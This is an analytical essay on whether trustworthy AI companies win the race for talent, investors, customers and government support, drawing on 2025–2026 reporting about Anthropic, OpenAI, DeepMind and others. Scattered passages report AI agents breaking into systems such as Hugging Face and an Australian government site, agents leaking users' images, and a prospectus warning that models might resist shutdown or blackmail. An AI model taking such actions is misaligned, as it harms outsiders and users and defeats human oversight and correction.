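Two firms have published figures on movement between AI companies. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, takes its figures from its own platform, which tracks more than 650 million professionals. Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at 10 companies, so it may have missed some people.

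The first two columns of figures below come from SignalFire, as reported in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* and Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*. The last column gives Zeki's figures, from Nolan.

| Company | Staff still there after two years | Engineers hired for each one lost, 2025 | Researchers and advanced engineers hired for each one lost, 2025 |
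|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (Google) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

SignalFire and Zeki report very different ratios of hires to departures for Anthropic, presumably because they count different jobs, but they rank the companies in the same order. Fortune (2025) reported that SignalFire also found engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

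A company that is growing quickly can have a high ratio of hires to departures even if its staff leave at an ordinary rate. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by about 97%. If those rates held in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost about 21. Growth therefore explains some of Anthropic's advantage but not all of it. Some of the remaining gap may exist because Anthropic's staff are newer on average, and people seldom leave a job in their first few months.

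The retention column avoids most of this problem because it covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic's retention rate is only two percentage points higher than DeepMind's. Anthropic was still a small company in those years, so the gap may amount to a few people.

More recent departures from DeepMind do not follow safety records very closely. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta ranked below OpenAI in the July safety index but hired 50% more of these departing staff. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of hiring among the companies fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Anthropic, which ranked first in the index, and Mistral, which failed it, gained the most.

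Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures: cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration about Google's position in the race, low morale, and the attraction of owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a stock-market listing. Safety was not among the reasons Nolan reported.

DeepMind's staff objected when the company, which had built its reputation on open-ended science, tightened its rules on publishing and moved people towards improving and selling Gemini. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". So researchers may well punish an employer that changes the working conditions it led them to expect. But a company could meet those expectations in full while breaking every promise it had made to the public.

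### Pay, share prices and good models

In 2025, Meta tried to recruit researchers with pay packages that TechRepublic described as worth hundreds of millions of dollars, possibly more than a billion. Mark Zuckerberg often approached the researchers personally. Amodei refused to match the offers, arguing that nobody should earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg happened to pick them. He said some Anthropic employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", and that Meta was trying to buy something that could not be bought, "alignment with the mission". By August, Meta had reportedly hired at least two people from Anthropic, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, both of whom had worked at Meta before.

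This is the best evidence that some researchers will turn down a fortune, but Amodei is not a neutral witness, and nobody outside Meta knows how many offers it made to Anthropic's staff. Sam Altman similarly said that a few great people had joined Meta but that none of OpenAI's best had accepted. OpenAI had lost both leaders of its superalignment team the year before. If its best researchers still stayed, then people can refuse such offers out of loyalty to colleagues, interest in their work or hopes for the company's shares, without any special trust in its promises.

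Shares were an especially good reason to stay at Anthropic. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) put the company's valuation at $61 billion in the middle of that year, and Mint put it at $170 billion soon afterwards. It had reached about $380 billion by February 2026, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, and $965 billion at the last private funding round. An employee whose shares were worth $5 million at the $61 billion valuation would have had about $79 million on paper at the $965 billion valuation, ignoring tax and dilution from new shares. Nobody could be sure of this growth in advance, but a researcher who expected even part of it could have refused Meta for purely financial reasons.

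Good models also attract people. Anthropic wants to hire engineers who write code with Claude every day, and Mint noted that the company's coding models had long been popular with them. Michael Shamos of Carnegie Mellon University told Mint that salary is a major factor in researchers' decisions. Mission, culture and having the most admired model of the moment count for more when the offers are fairly similar.

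The timing of Anthropic's hiring advantage gives the counterclaim some support. SignalFire recorded the advantage in May 2025, before the growth that, according to the Los Angeles Times, took Anthropic past OpenAI after the release of Claude Code late that year. So researchers did not join Anthropic only because it was already ahead. Heather Doshay, a partner at SignalFire, said candidates named it as their dream company more often than any other, and she considered its outspokenness about safety a huge draw.

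Anthropic gave up its general pause pledge in February 2026, which offers a rough test of whether the pledge had attracted people. If it had been a major attraction, hiring should have suffered. But Anthropic was the leading destination for people leaving DeepMind over a period split evenly before and after the change, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, joined that summer. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on thezvi, that the company had about 5,300 employees by the end of September.

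Researchers may still care about broken or weakened pledges. Anthropic defied the Pentagon over its use restrictions in the same weeks, which may have won back any trust it lost through the revision. Its share price was also rising fast. But any loss was too small to show up in these figures, and a company deciding whether to keep an expensive pledge would probably notice that.

### Candidates who name a responsible practice

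In his essay of November 30, 2026, Amodei wrote that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic had recruited joined because it was known for "some responsible or positive practice X". When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He said those companies almost always become much more interested in X after hearing this from a few candidates.

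Mowshowitz, who quoted the passage on thezvi, called this a cool dynamic but doubted that the candidates' statements show what drew them to Anthropic. Anthropic hires partly for cultural fit, so a candidate who wants the job has a reason to cite a given factor whether or not it mattered. Rivals then get a false impression of how much that factor helps with recruiting. He still thought the effects were usually good.

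Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates how they would react if the company gave up building AI for the sake of safety and its shares became worthless, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, which relayed earlier reports. The question encourages candidates to sound committed, so a person who cares about the mission and a person who has guessed the right answer may sound identical. One anonymous candidate, whose account nobody has verified, admitted online to being unhappy with that outcome. The question might still put off people who are interested only in the money, and if it does, Anthropic's staff would be more likely than a rival's to object when the company broke a promise.

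Even if Amodei's account is accurate, the advantage it describes is temporary. Once rivals adopt the practice that attracts candidates to Anthropic, those candidates no longer have that reason to prefer it. If the practice burdens rivals equally, Anthropic is no longer at a disadvantage in the race either, and the whole industry behaves better. Amodei wants this result from a "race to the top", but it would make responsible behaviour normal without making the most responsible company more likely to win.

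Rivals can imitate some practices more easily than others. A company can start publishing a risk report within months. A record of keeping promises that require sacrifice is much harder to build, because the company first has to face such a sacrifice. Amodei's X covers both kinds of practice.

### When OpenAI's staff backed Altman

Researchers can also punish people who try to enforce a promise. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose legal duty was to the mission, dismissed Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors brought him back and resigned. According to the letter, the directors had told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission.

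The board put the mission ahead of the company, as the structure had supposedly guaranteed it could, but more than 90% of the staff sided against it, and the directors lost. A rival could have hired almost an entire frontier laboratory over a weekend, and no charter could have kept the researchers from leaving.

The staff may still have cared about promises. The board barely explained its decision, so employees had little reason to think they were choosing between Altman and safety. Many of them trusted Altman more than they trusted the directors. The crisis also threatened a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. And it would have been uncomfortable to refuse to sign the letter when nearly every colleague was signing. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted as a director to remove Altman and then signed the letter.

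The episode still seriously weakens the counterclaim. Researchers' ability to leave is supposed to discipline companies that break their word, but on the most important occasion so far it protected a chief executive from the people responsible for holding him to the mission. Employees respond to what they believe about the people involved, and a chief executive can usually shape those beliefs much better than a part-time director can.

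### Resignations over safety

Six months later, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team, left OpenAI. The team reportedly never received the computing power the company had promised it. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and he joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo had left shortly before because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. His refusal is much better evidence of principle than anything a candidate says in an interview. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.

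None of this visibly slowed OpenAI. Its research and engineering staff roughly doubled each year, by Zeki's estimate, and in 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, left Google to join it. That summer, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

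People who resign over safety often work on safety, so their departure hurts a company's precautions more than its speed. It also leaves fewer people inside to object the next time. If the most principled employees leave and their replacements are less bothered by broken promises, resignations could make later promises easier to break.

Anthropic is the main exception. Researchers worried about safety left OpenAI and founded it in 2021, and within five years it had become OpenAI's chief rival. OpenAI carried on, but it lost some of its most capable people and a large part of the market to Anthropic. Such a loss could eventually change who wins a race. But it took years to matter, and the founders needed billions of dollars from investors, which a researcher who quits today may not find.

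Anthropic has since had resignations too. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left in early 2026 over his concerns about the dangers of AI, and City AM repeated reports that changes to the company's safety policy were part of the reason. Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger point by point in his first essay on pacing, but did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. Coxon's complaint was therefore more about the company's refusal to make that commitment than about a broken promise.

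Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. Two researchers out of thousands of employees could hardly have delayed these releases. Coxon's warning may have added to the pressure to delay training later, though Amodei gave other reasons for the delay.

The stock-market listing will make it easier to see why people stay at Anthropic. Until November 2026, anyone who left risked giving up shares that were growing in value and difficult to sell. Palazzolo raised the question in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the first day of trading, when many employees were about to become millionaires, if not billionaires. The answer will take time because the restrictions on selling shares end in stages. Once they have ended, employees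 will need the job less, so those who stay will more likely be there because they like the work or believe in the mission. They will also be able to afford to resign over a broken promise, which should make the threat of resignation more credible.

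## Whether trustworthiness attracts investors and customers

Frontier companies need outside money even more than they need particular researchers, because they spend most of it on computing. Governments at war have similarly long depended on lenders. The best-known historical case supports the view that binding promises can help an actor compete. After 1688 the English government, which had bound itself to repay its debts, outspent France, a larger rival that was freer to default.

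### Why lenders preferred a government that could not default

Lending to England's Stuart kings was risky. They forced wealthy subjects to lend and repaid them late, and in 1672 Charles II suspended most payments to his bankers. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made such defaults much harder. Parliament now had to approve taxes and loans, and it assigned the income from particular taxes to particular debts. From 1694 the Bank of England handled much of the borrowing, so a government that cheated its lenders risked losing its main source of new loans. Many lenders also had seats or allies in Parliament.

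The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697 and £78 million in 1750. The government paid 14% interest on some long-term loans in the early 1690s, but only 3% by the 1730s. With £1 million a year to spend on interest, a government can carry a debt of about £7 million at 14% and about £33 million at 3%.

Kenneth Schultz and Weingast applied the argument to long rivalries between states in *The Democratic Advantage* (2003). Lenders charge a ruler more if he is free to default, and eventually refuse to lend at all. He must then raise taxes sharply in wartime or stop fighting. A government whose creditors can punish a default borrows more cheaply and spreads the cost of a war over decades, so it can fight longer. Britain had roughly a third of France's population, but it got the better of France in most of their wars between 1689 and 1815. French kings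 cut or suspended payments on their debts several times in that period, including 1759 and 1770. But Britain lost the American War of Independence to opponents who borrowed on much worse terms.

Later historians have questioned how much the revolution of 1688 had to do with it:

- Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that British borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for decades, and followed wars more closely than political reforms.
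- David Stasavage argued that lenders' confidence depended on whether the Whigs, the party closest to the government's creditors, were in power.
- Gregory Clark (1996) found that returns on private land and loans hardly changed in 1688, which suggests that property in general had already been fairly safe.
- John Brewer and Patrick O'Brien emphasised Britain's unusually effective tax collectors, who gave lenders a practical reason to expect repayment.

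These objections weaken the claim that a new constitution quickly made the government trustworthy. They weaken the comparison with France much less, because the state that paid its debts more reliably did borrow at lower interest rates. But its rate took about 40 years to fall to 3%, and an AI race may end long before a company can build a reputation that slowly.

The trust in the English case was also narrow. Lenders expected the government to repay them and did not need it to treat anyone else well. Investors eagerly bought shares in the South Sea Company, founded in 1711, which took over a large part of the government's debt and later held a contract to supply enslaved Africans to Spanish America.

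A pause pledge mainly protects the public, so lenders have much less reason to pay for it. Investors have even less reason to pay for a benefit-sharing promise, because it gives away money that would otherwise go to them, as SoftBank's condition for investing in OpenAI illustrated. The English case is therefore good evidence that race winners repay their creditors, but not that they share their winnings with anyone else.

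### Customers who wanted a lenient inspector

Two studies of customers reach opposite conclusions about competition. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 inspection stations in the United States. The stations were private businesses that tested cars for the government. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, but other people would have to breathe the exhaust from any polluting cars that did.

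Stations with more competitors nearby passed a considerably higher share of cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, so strict stations lost business to lenient ones. The study is observational, and crowded areas may differ from others in ways the researchers did not capture. But both findings fit the idea that customers used competition to shop for leniency. Rules that limited what stations could charge probably made this worse, since stations could not attract drivers with lower prices.

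In *Competition Fosters Trust* (2012), Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran ran laboratory markets in which a buyer had to decide whether to trust a seller, who could then deliver good quality or cheat. They measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved:

- When sellers were anonymous, efficiency was only about a twelfth of the maximum.
- When buyers could identify sellers and remember how they had behaved, efficiency quadrupled to about a third.
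- Showing buyers every seller's complete history brought no further improvement.
- When buyers could also choose which seller to deal with, the trust problem almost disappeared, even if they had little information.

Competition made sellers more honest because a buyer who had seen a seller cheat could go to another one. It made the inspection stations less honest because their customers benefited from the cheating. In both settings, competition gave customers more of what they wanted, so buyers will reward a promise that protects them but may punish one that protects somebody else at their expense.

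The same three researchers added price competition in a later experiment, published in 2016. Efficiency fell because buyers gave too little weight to sellers' reputations once they could also compare prices. This result matters for AI companies, whose prices have been falling quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026 and that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

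Some AI safety promises protect customers as well as the public. A business that gives an agent access to its files has good reason to want it to follow instructions. In September OpenAI admitted that its agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Customers would probably punish that kind of failure. They have less reason to punish a break-in at an Australian government website, and even less reason to reward a company for delaying a model they want to use.

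### What Anthropic's customers pay for

Anthropic, which had the best grade in the July safety index, was also one of the fastest-growing businesses in history. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. It reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures collected by Lasn in *Anthropic Has No Moat*. Khaleej Times reported in *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) that, by the end of September, 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025.

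Explanations for this growth mostly leave out trust. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, and Khaleej Times emphasised demand for its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's IPO prospectus, as quoted by Lasn, described a strategy that "prioritizes model capability as a principal source of differentiation". Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80% of the company's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If customers move to new models that quickly, a company that holds one back for several months gives up much of what it could have earned from it.

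Customers can also leave fairly easily. Lasn, a developer who prefers Claude to its rivals, wrote that a customer could replace it with another model in an afternoon. The Los Angeles Times noted that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue, and that many customers had no long-term contract. On the developer platform Vercel, models that anyone can download handled 13% of text traffic in April and more than half in August, though Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Many developers evidently use the cheapest model that can do a job and pay Anthropic for harder jobs.

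The third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test of whether customers choose the more careful company. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and more incidents followed. If customers cared strongly about harm to outsiders, Anthropic should have gained on OpenAI. Instead, its quarterly revenue growth fell from about 145% to about 47%, based on reported figures that imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third.

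Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that Anthropic had struggled that quarter compared with OpenAI and others. He blamed a period when its models were weaker in practice, noting that people disliked several versions of Opus while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentioned issues with Fable's data retention, which concerns how Anthropic treats its customers' information.

Other factors complicate this test. Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models that summer, so it did not offer customers an incident-free alternative. Price cuts may also have held down its revenue. Its annualised revenue rose by another $10 billion in October, after the release of Opus 5.5, but that was close to the third quarter's rate of growth. Still, OpenAI's most serious safety failures do not seem to have driven many customers to Anthropic.

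### The users who switched after the Pentagon dispute

Consumers' behavior gave the counterclaim better support in February 2026, when Anthropic kept its restrictions on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract. Claude rose in Apple's download charts as part of a wider switch from ChatGPT. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's mobile app almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before. Claude's American downloads rose by 51% the same day.

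Some of this enthusiasm had other causes. Earlier that month, Anthropic had used Super Bowl ads to mock the arrival of ads in ChatGPT and promise that Claude would stay ad-free. That promise directly benefits users. The surveillance restriction also protects many of them, since Americans would be the ones surveilled. The autonomous weapons restriction is a purer case of a promise that protects outsiders, but nobody can tell how many people switched because of it.

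Switching also cost little, since both companies offer free versions and a paying subscriber could cancel one service and start the other for a similar price. The protest did not reduce ChatGPT's user numbers for long. OpenAI had reported 900 million weekly users in February, and by the autumn it had about a billion.

A wave of new users can still be worth a lot to Anthropic. According to its prospectus, as reported in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, people who try Claude become advocates for it at work, and whole organisations then adopt it. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute. Some of that increase may have begun with people who downloaded Claude in protest, but revenue was already growing very fast and the company was also releasing better models.

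In his essay of November 30, Amodei wrote that customers, like job candidates, can make rivals more interested in a responsible practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying this happens "almost without fail" with candidates but only "sometimes" with customers. The claim about customers is fairly modest, given that Amodei is the chief executive who benefits most from the idea.

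### What the prospectus said about safety

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. It devoted 93 of the 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These risks included the possibility that its models would resist being shut down or resort to blackmail.

Yeni Şafak reported that the company also warned that its precautions could slow its progress compared with "competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". The argument that a race favours promise-breakers starts from this same claim, and the company making it is the one best known for disagreeing with that argument.

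Anthropic did not say how large a burden its safety work is. Hindustan Times reported that an early draft called the work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. The company had said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety during a sample week in July. Moving all of that to other research would have given those projects only about 6% more. That figure leaves out staff time and lost sales, but it suggests that safety research itself is a small burden and delays are the larger one.

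The prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had recently delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to make the model harder to steal. Tech Trenches pointed out that this was apparently the same delay Amodei announced as a safety measure on November 30. Amodei had also written in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June.

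The prospectus was much less ambitious about slowing down in general than Amodei's essays were. Mowshowitz reviewed it on thezvi and concluded that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would not slow development on its own. According to him, the company's central plan was to have its models help build their successors, and it told investors that it would lose to rivals if this failed. He thought Anthropic was understating both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

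Investors had read all this, yet demand for the shares was nearly seven times the supply, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. The company sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. So a delay of over a month and a reputation for caution did not frighten investors away, but it is much less clear that these attracted them. The company's growth is at least as likely an explanation for the demand. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) called the company's rise meteoric and quoted a stock analyst who said nobody had seen a company "grow this fast [and] be this dominant".

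Investors have some self-interested reasons to value caution. When liability makes harm to outsiders expensive, investors gain from a company's promise to avoid it. Anthropic told investors that insurers might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe, so a careless company could ruin its shareholders as well as its victims. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, suggested that the largest companies call for caution partly to present themselves as the safest bet for investors.

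A careful company's rivals share some of the benefit of its care. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier company could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If so, a reckless rival can harm Anthropic's business even if Anthropic does nothing wrong, and Anthropic's precautions help protect the reputation of rivals that spend less on them.

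Investors have also reacted badly to the idea of a wider slowdown. Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $600 billion in value in the two trading days after Amodei's first essay, as traders worried that slower development would reduce chip purchases. Hindustan Times reported that prices recovered after Amodei and Altman stressed that they would keep investing, and that excitement about a new Meta product helped. Anthropic's own shares rose on November 30, when Amodei announced the training delay. But Tech Trenches noted that MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it regardless of the delay.

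According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's duties as a public benefit corporation extend to the people its conduct affects. But while investors can sue if the prospectus misled them, members of the public have no similar claim if the company rushes out a dangerous model.

### Whether capital followed trust or growth

Trust seems to have mattered most when Anthropic was new. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long supported work on AI risk, led a funding round of $124 million. The next year Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who was also a prominent supporter of work on catastrophic risks and was later convicted of fraud, led one of $580 million. Both men backed founders who had left OpenAI over safety, and they cannot have been responding to revenue, because Anthropic did not yet have a product to sell.

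Those two rounds supplied about half a percent of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by the end of June 2026. They helped it enter the race, which could be decisive for a start-up, but it needed investors with broader motives to stay in. In September 2025 it raised $13 billion from a group that included Qatar's state investment fund, according to Euro2day's *Anthropic*. Amodei had earlier worried about taking money from authoritarian countries, but he told employees in a memo that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He set aside his concern, which was never a public commitment, under the same pressure.

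In December 2025, Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* put OpenAI's total fundraising at $58 billion and Anthropic's at $27.3 billion. OpenAI raised another $122 billion by the end of March, which would bring its total to roughly $180 billion. Anthropic has since overtaken it, with about $259 billion after the share offering.

Anthropic's fundraising accelerated in the same year that it gave up its general pause pledge. The change that helped it was growth in its revenue. The timing of the two companies' listings also affects the comparison, because OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. Altman said it would not do so in 2026, citing safety concerns, while Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI wanted to see first how investors received Anthropic's listing.

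News reports give several different figures for Anthropic's offering and for the one that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, held in June. Most of the disagreement disappears once the parts are separated:

| | Anthropic, November 2026 | SpaceX, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main offering | $81.3 billion | $75.0 billion |
| With the banks' extra shares | $93.5 billion | $85.7 billion |
| Private sale to business partners | $26.0 billion | None reported |
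| Total | $119.5 billion | $85.7 billion |

The final Anthropic figures come from Anthropic (2026), and the SpaceX figures come from CNA's *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe*. Many reports gave Anthropic's total as $107.3 billion because they added the private sale to the main offering before the banks had bought their extra shares. Anthropic's seven founders sold some of the shares, so the company received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion. Some reports round SpaceX's larger figure to $86 billion. Anthropic's offering was bigger with or without the extra shares, but comparing its $119.5 billion with SpaceX's $75 billion exaggerates the difference.

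Owning xAI, which had a failing safety grade, did not prevent SpaceX from holding a record share sale, in which investors placed more than $250 billion of orders. The sale is weak evidence that investors trusted xAI's promises, because they were also buying a rocket business and a satellite internet service. xAI's own fundraising is more informative. The company announced a $20 billion funding round in January 2026, while regulators in several countries were looking into Grok's production of sexualised images of real people without their consent. Most of the people in those images were not xAI's investors or customers.

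Some of Anthropic's investors had another reason to invest, because they gain when it expands whether or not they trust its safety promises. The buyers in its private share sale included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip companies. Most of them sell chips or computing power to Anthropic, or supply companies that do. Nvidia alone planned to buy $10 billion of shares.

More capital may not have made Anthropic much faster, at least in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz noted on thezvi that the company still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. A company in that position lacks chips and data centres more than cash, although its contracts for computing power will require a great deal of money later.

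Some of that money will go to a rival. Anthropic has committed to pay SpaceX's AI business $120.5 billion for computing, according to the Los Angeles Times, slightly more than it raised from the share offering and private sale combined. Even if customers and investors chose Anthropic entirely for its trustworthiness, a good part of their money would help finance a competitor that made fewer promises and received a failing grade for safety.

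## Whether governments back companies that keep their restrictions

Governments can help or hurt a frontier company in ways that investors cannot. They decide who may work on classified projects, and they can block a company's exports or forbid other companies to deal with it. In 2026 the American government used several of these powers against Anthropic after the company refused to drop two use restrictions. The dispute is the closest example so far of what happens when a frontier company keeps a demanding promise and its rivals do not.

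### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon originally bought Claude with Anthropic's restrictions in place. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, used a special version called Claude Gov. Its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

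The limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude, so it relied on the department to keep the agreement.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might instead declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and force it to supply Claude without the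 restrictions.

Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to the military. Several agencies cut off Claude the same day. On March 4 Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, which Hegseth had made under two laws.

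### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Yet OpenAI says it has similar limits. In principles published in July, the company said its defence contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

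If the limits are the same, the restrictions alone cannot explain why the government treated the two companies so differently. The wording may matter, though outsiders cannot compare the full contracts. The contract extract OpenAI published in February allowed all lawful purposes, and ruled out independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The department could loosen such a limit by changing its policy, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same. OpenAI strengthened the surveillance wording within days, and its July principles are firmer than the February extract.

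The companies' relations with the administration may also have mattered. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the concerns it had and would never hold a veto over the department. Officials later complained that Anthropic had been hostile in the press. A supplier can lose a government's favour by arguing about a limit in public, even if a quieter rival gets a similar limit.

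### Who should decide how the military uses AI

According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*, the government holds that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove Amodei. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their tools will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, stated in a court declaration that its leaders had once said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions.

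Anthropic objected to Claude's use in autonomous weapons mainly because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough and the consequences of a mistake were too grave. Its objection to mass surveillance was about rights. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to follow the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

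The government's argument is a good reason to buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. As models improve, Anthropic's argument about reliability should weaken, while its argument about rights should grow stronger because better models make surveillance easier.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on March 9, because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no sign that Anthropic would do so.

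By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that officials could not trust the company. Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract and written, "I think we are very close here." Agencies later also discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

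Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). But she accepted that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

But Anthropic lost the Washington case. In April the federal appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the second designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during the Iran war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

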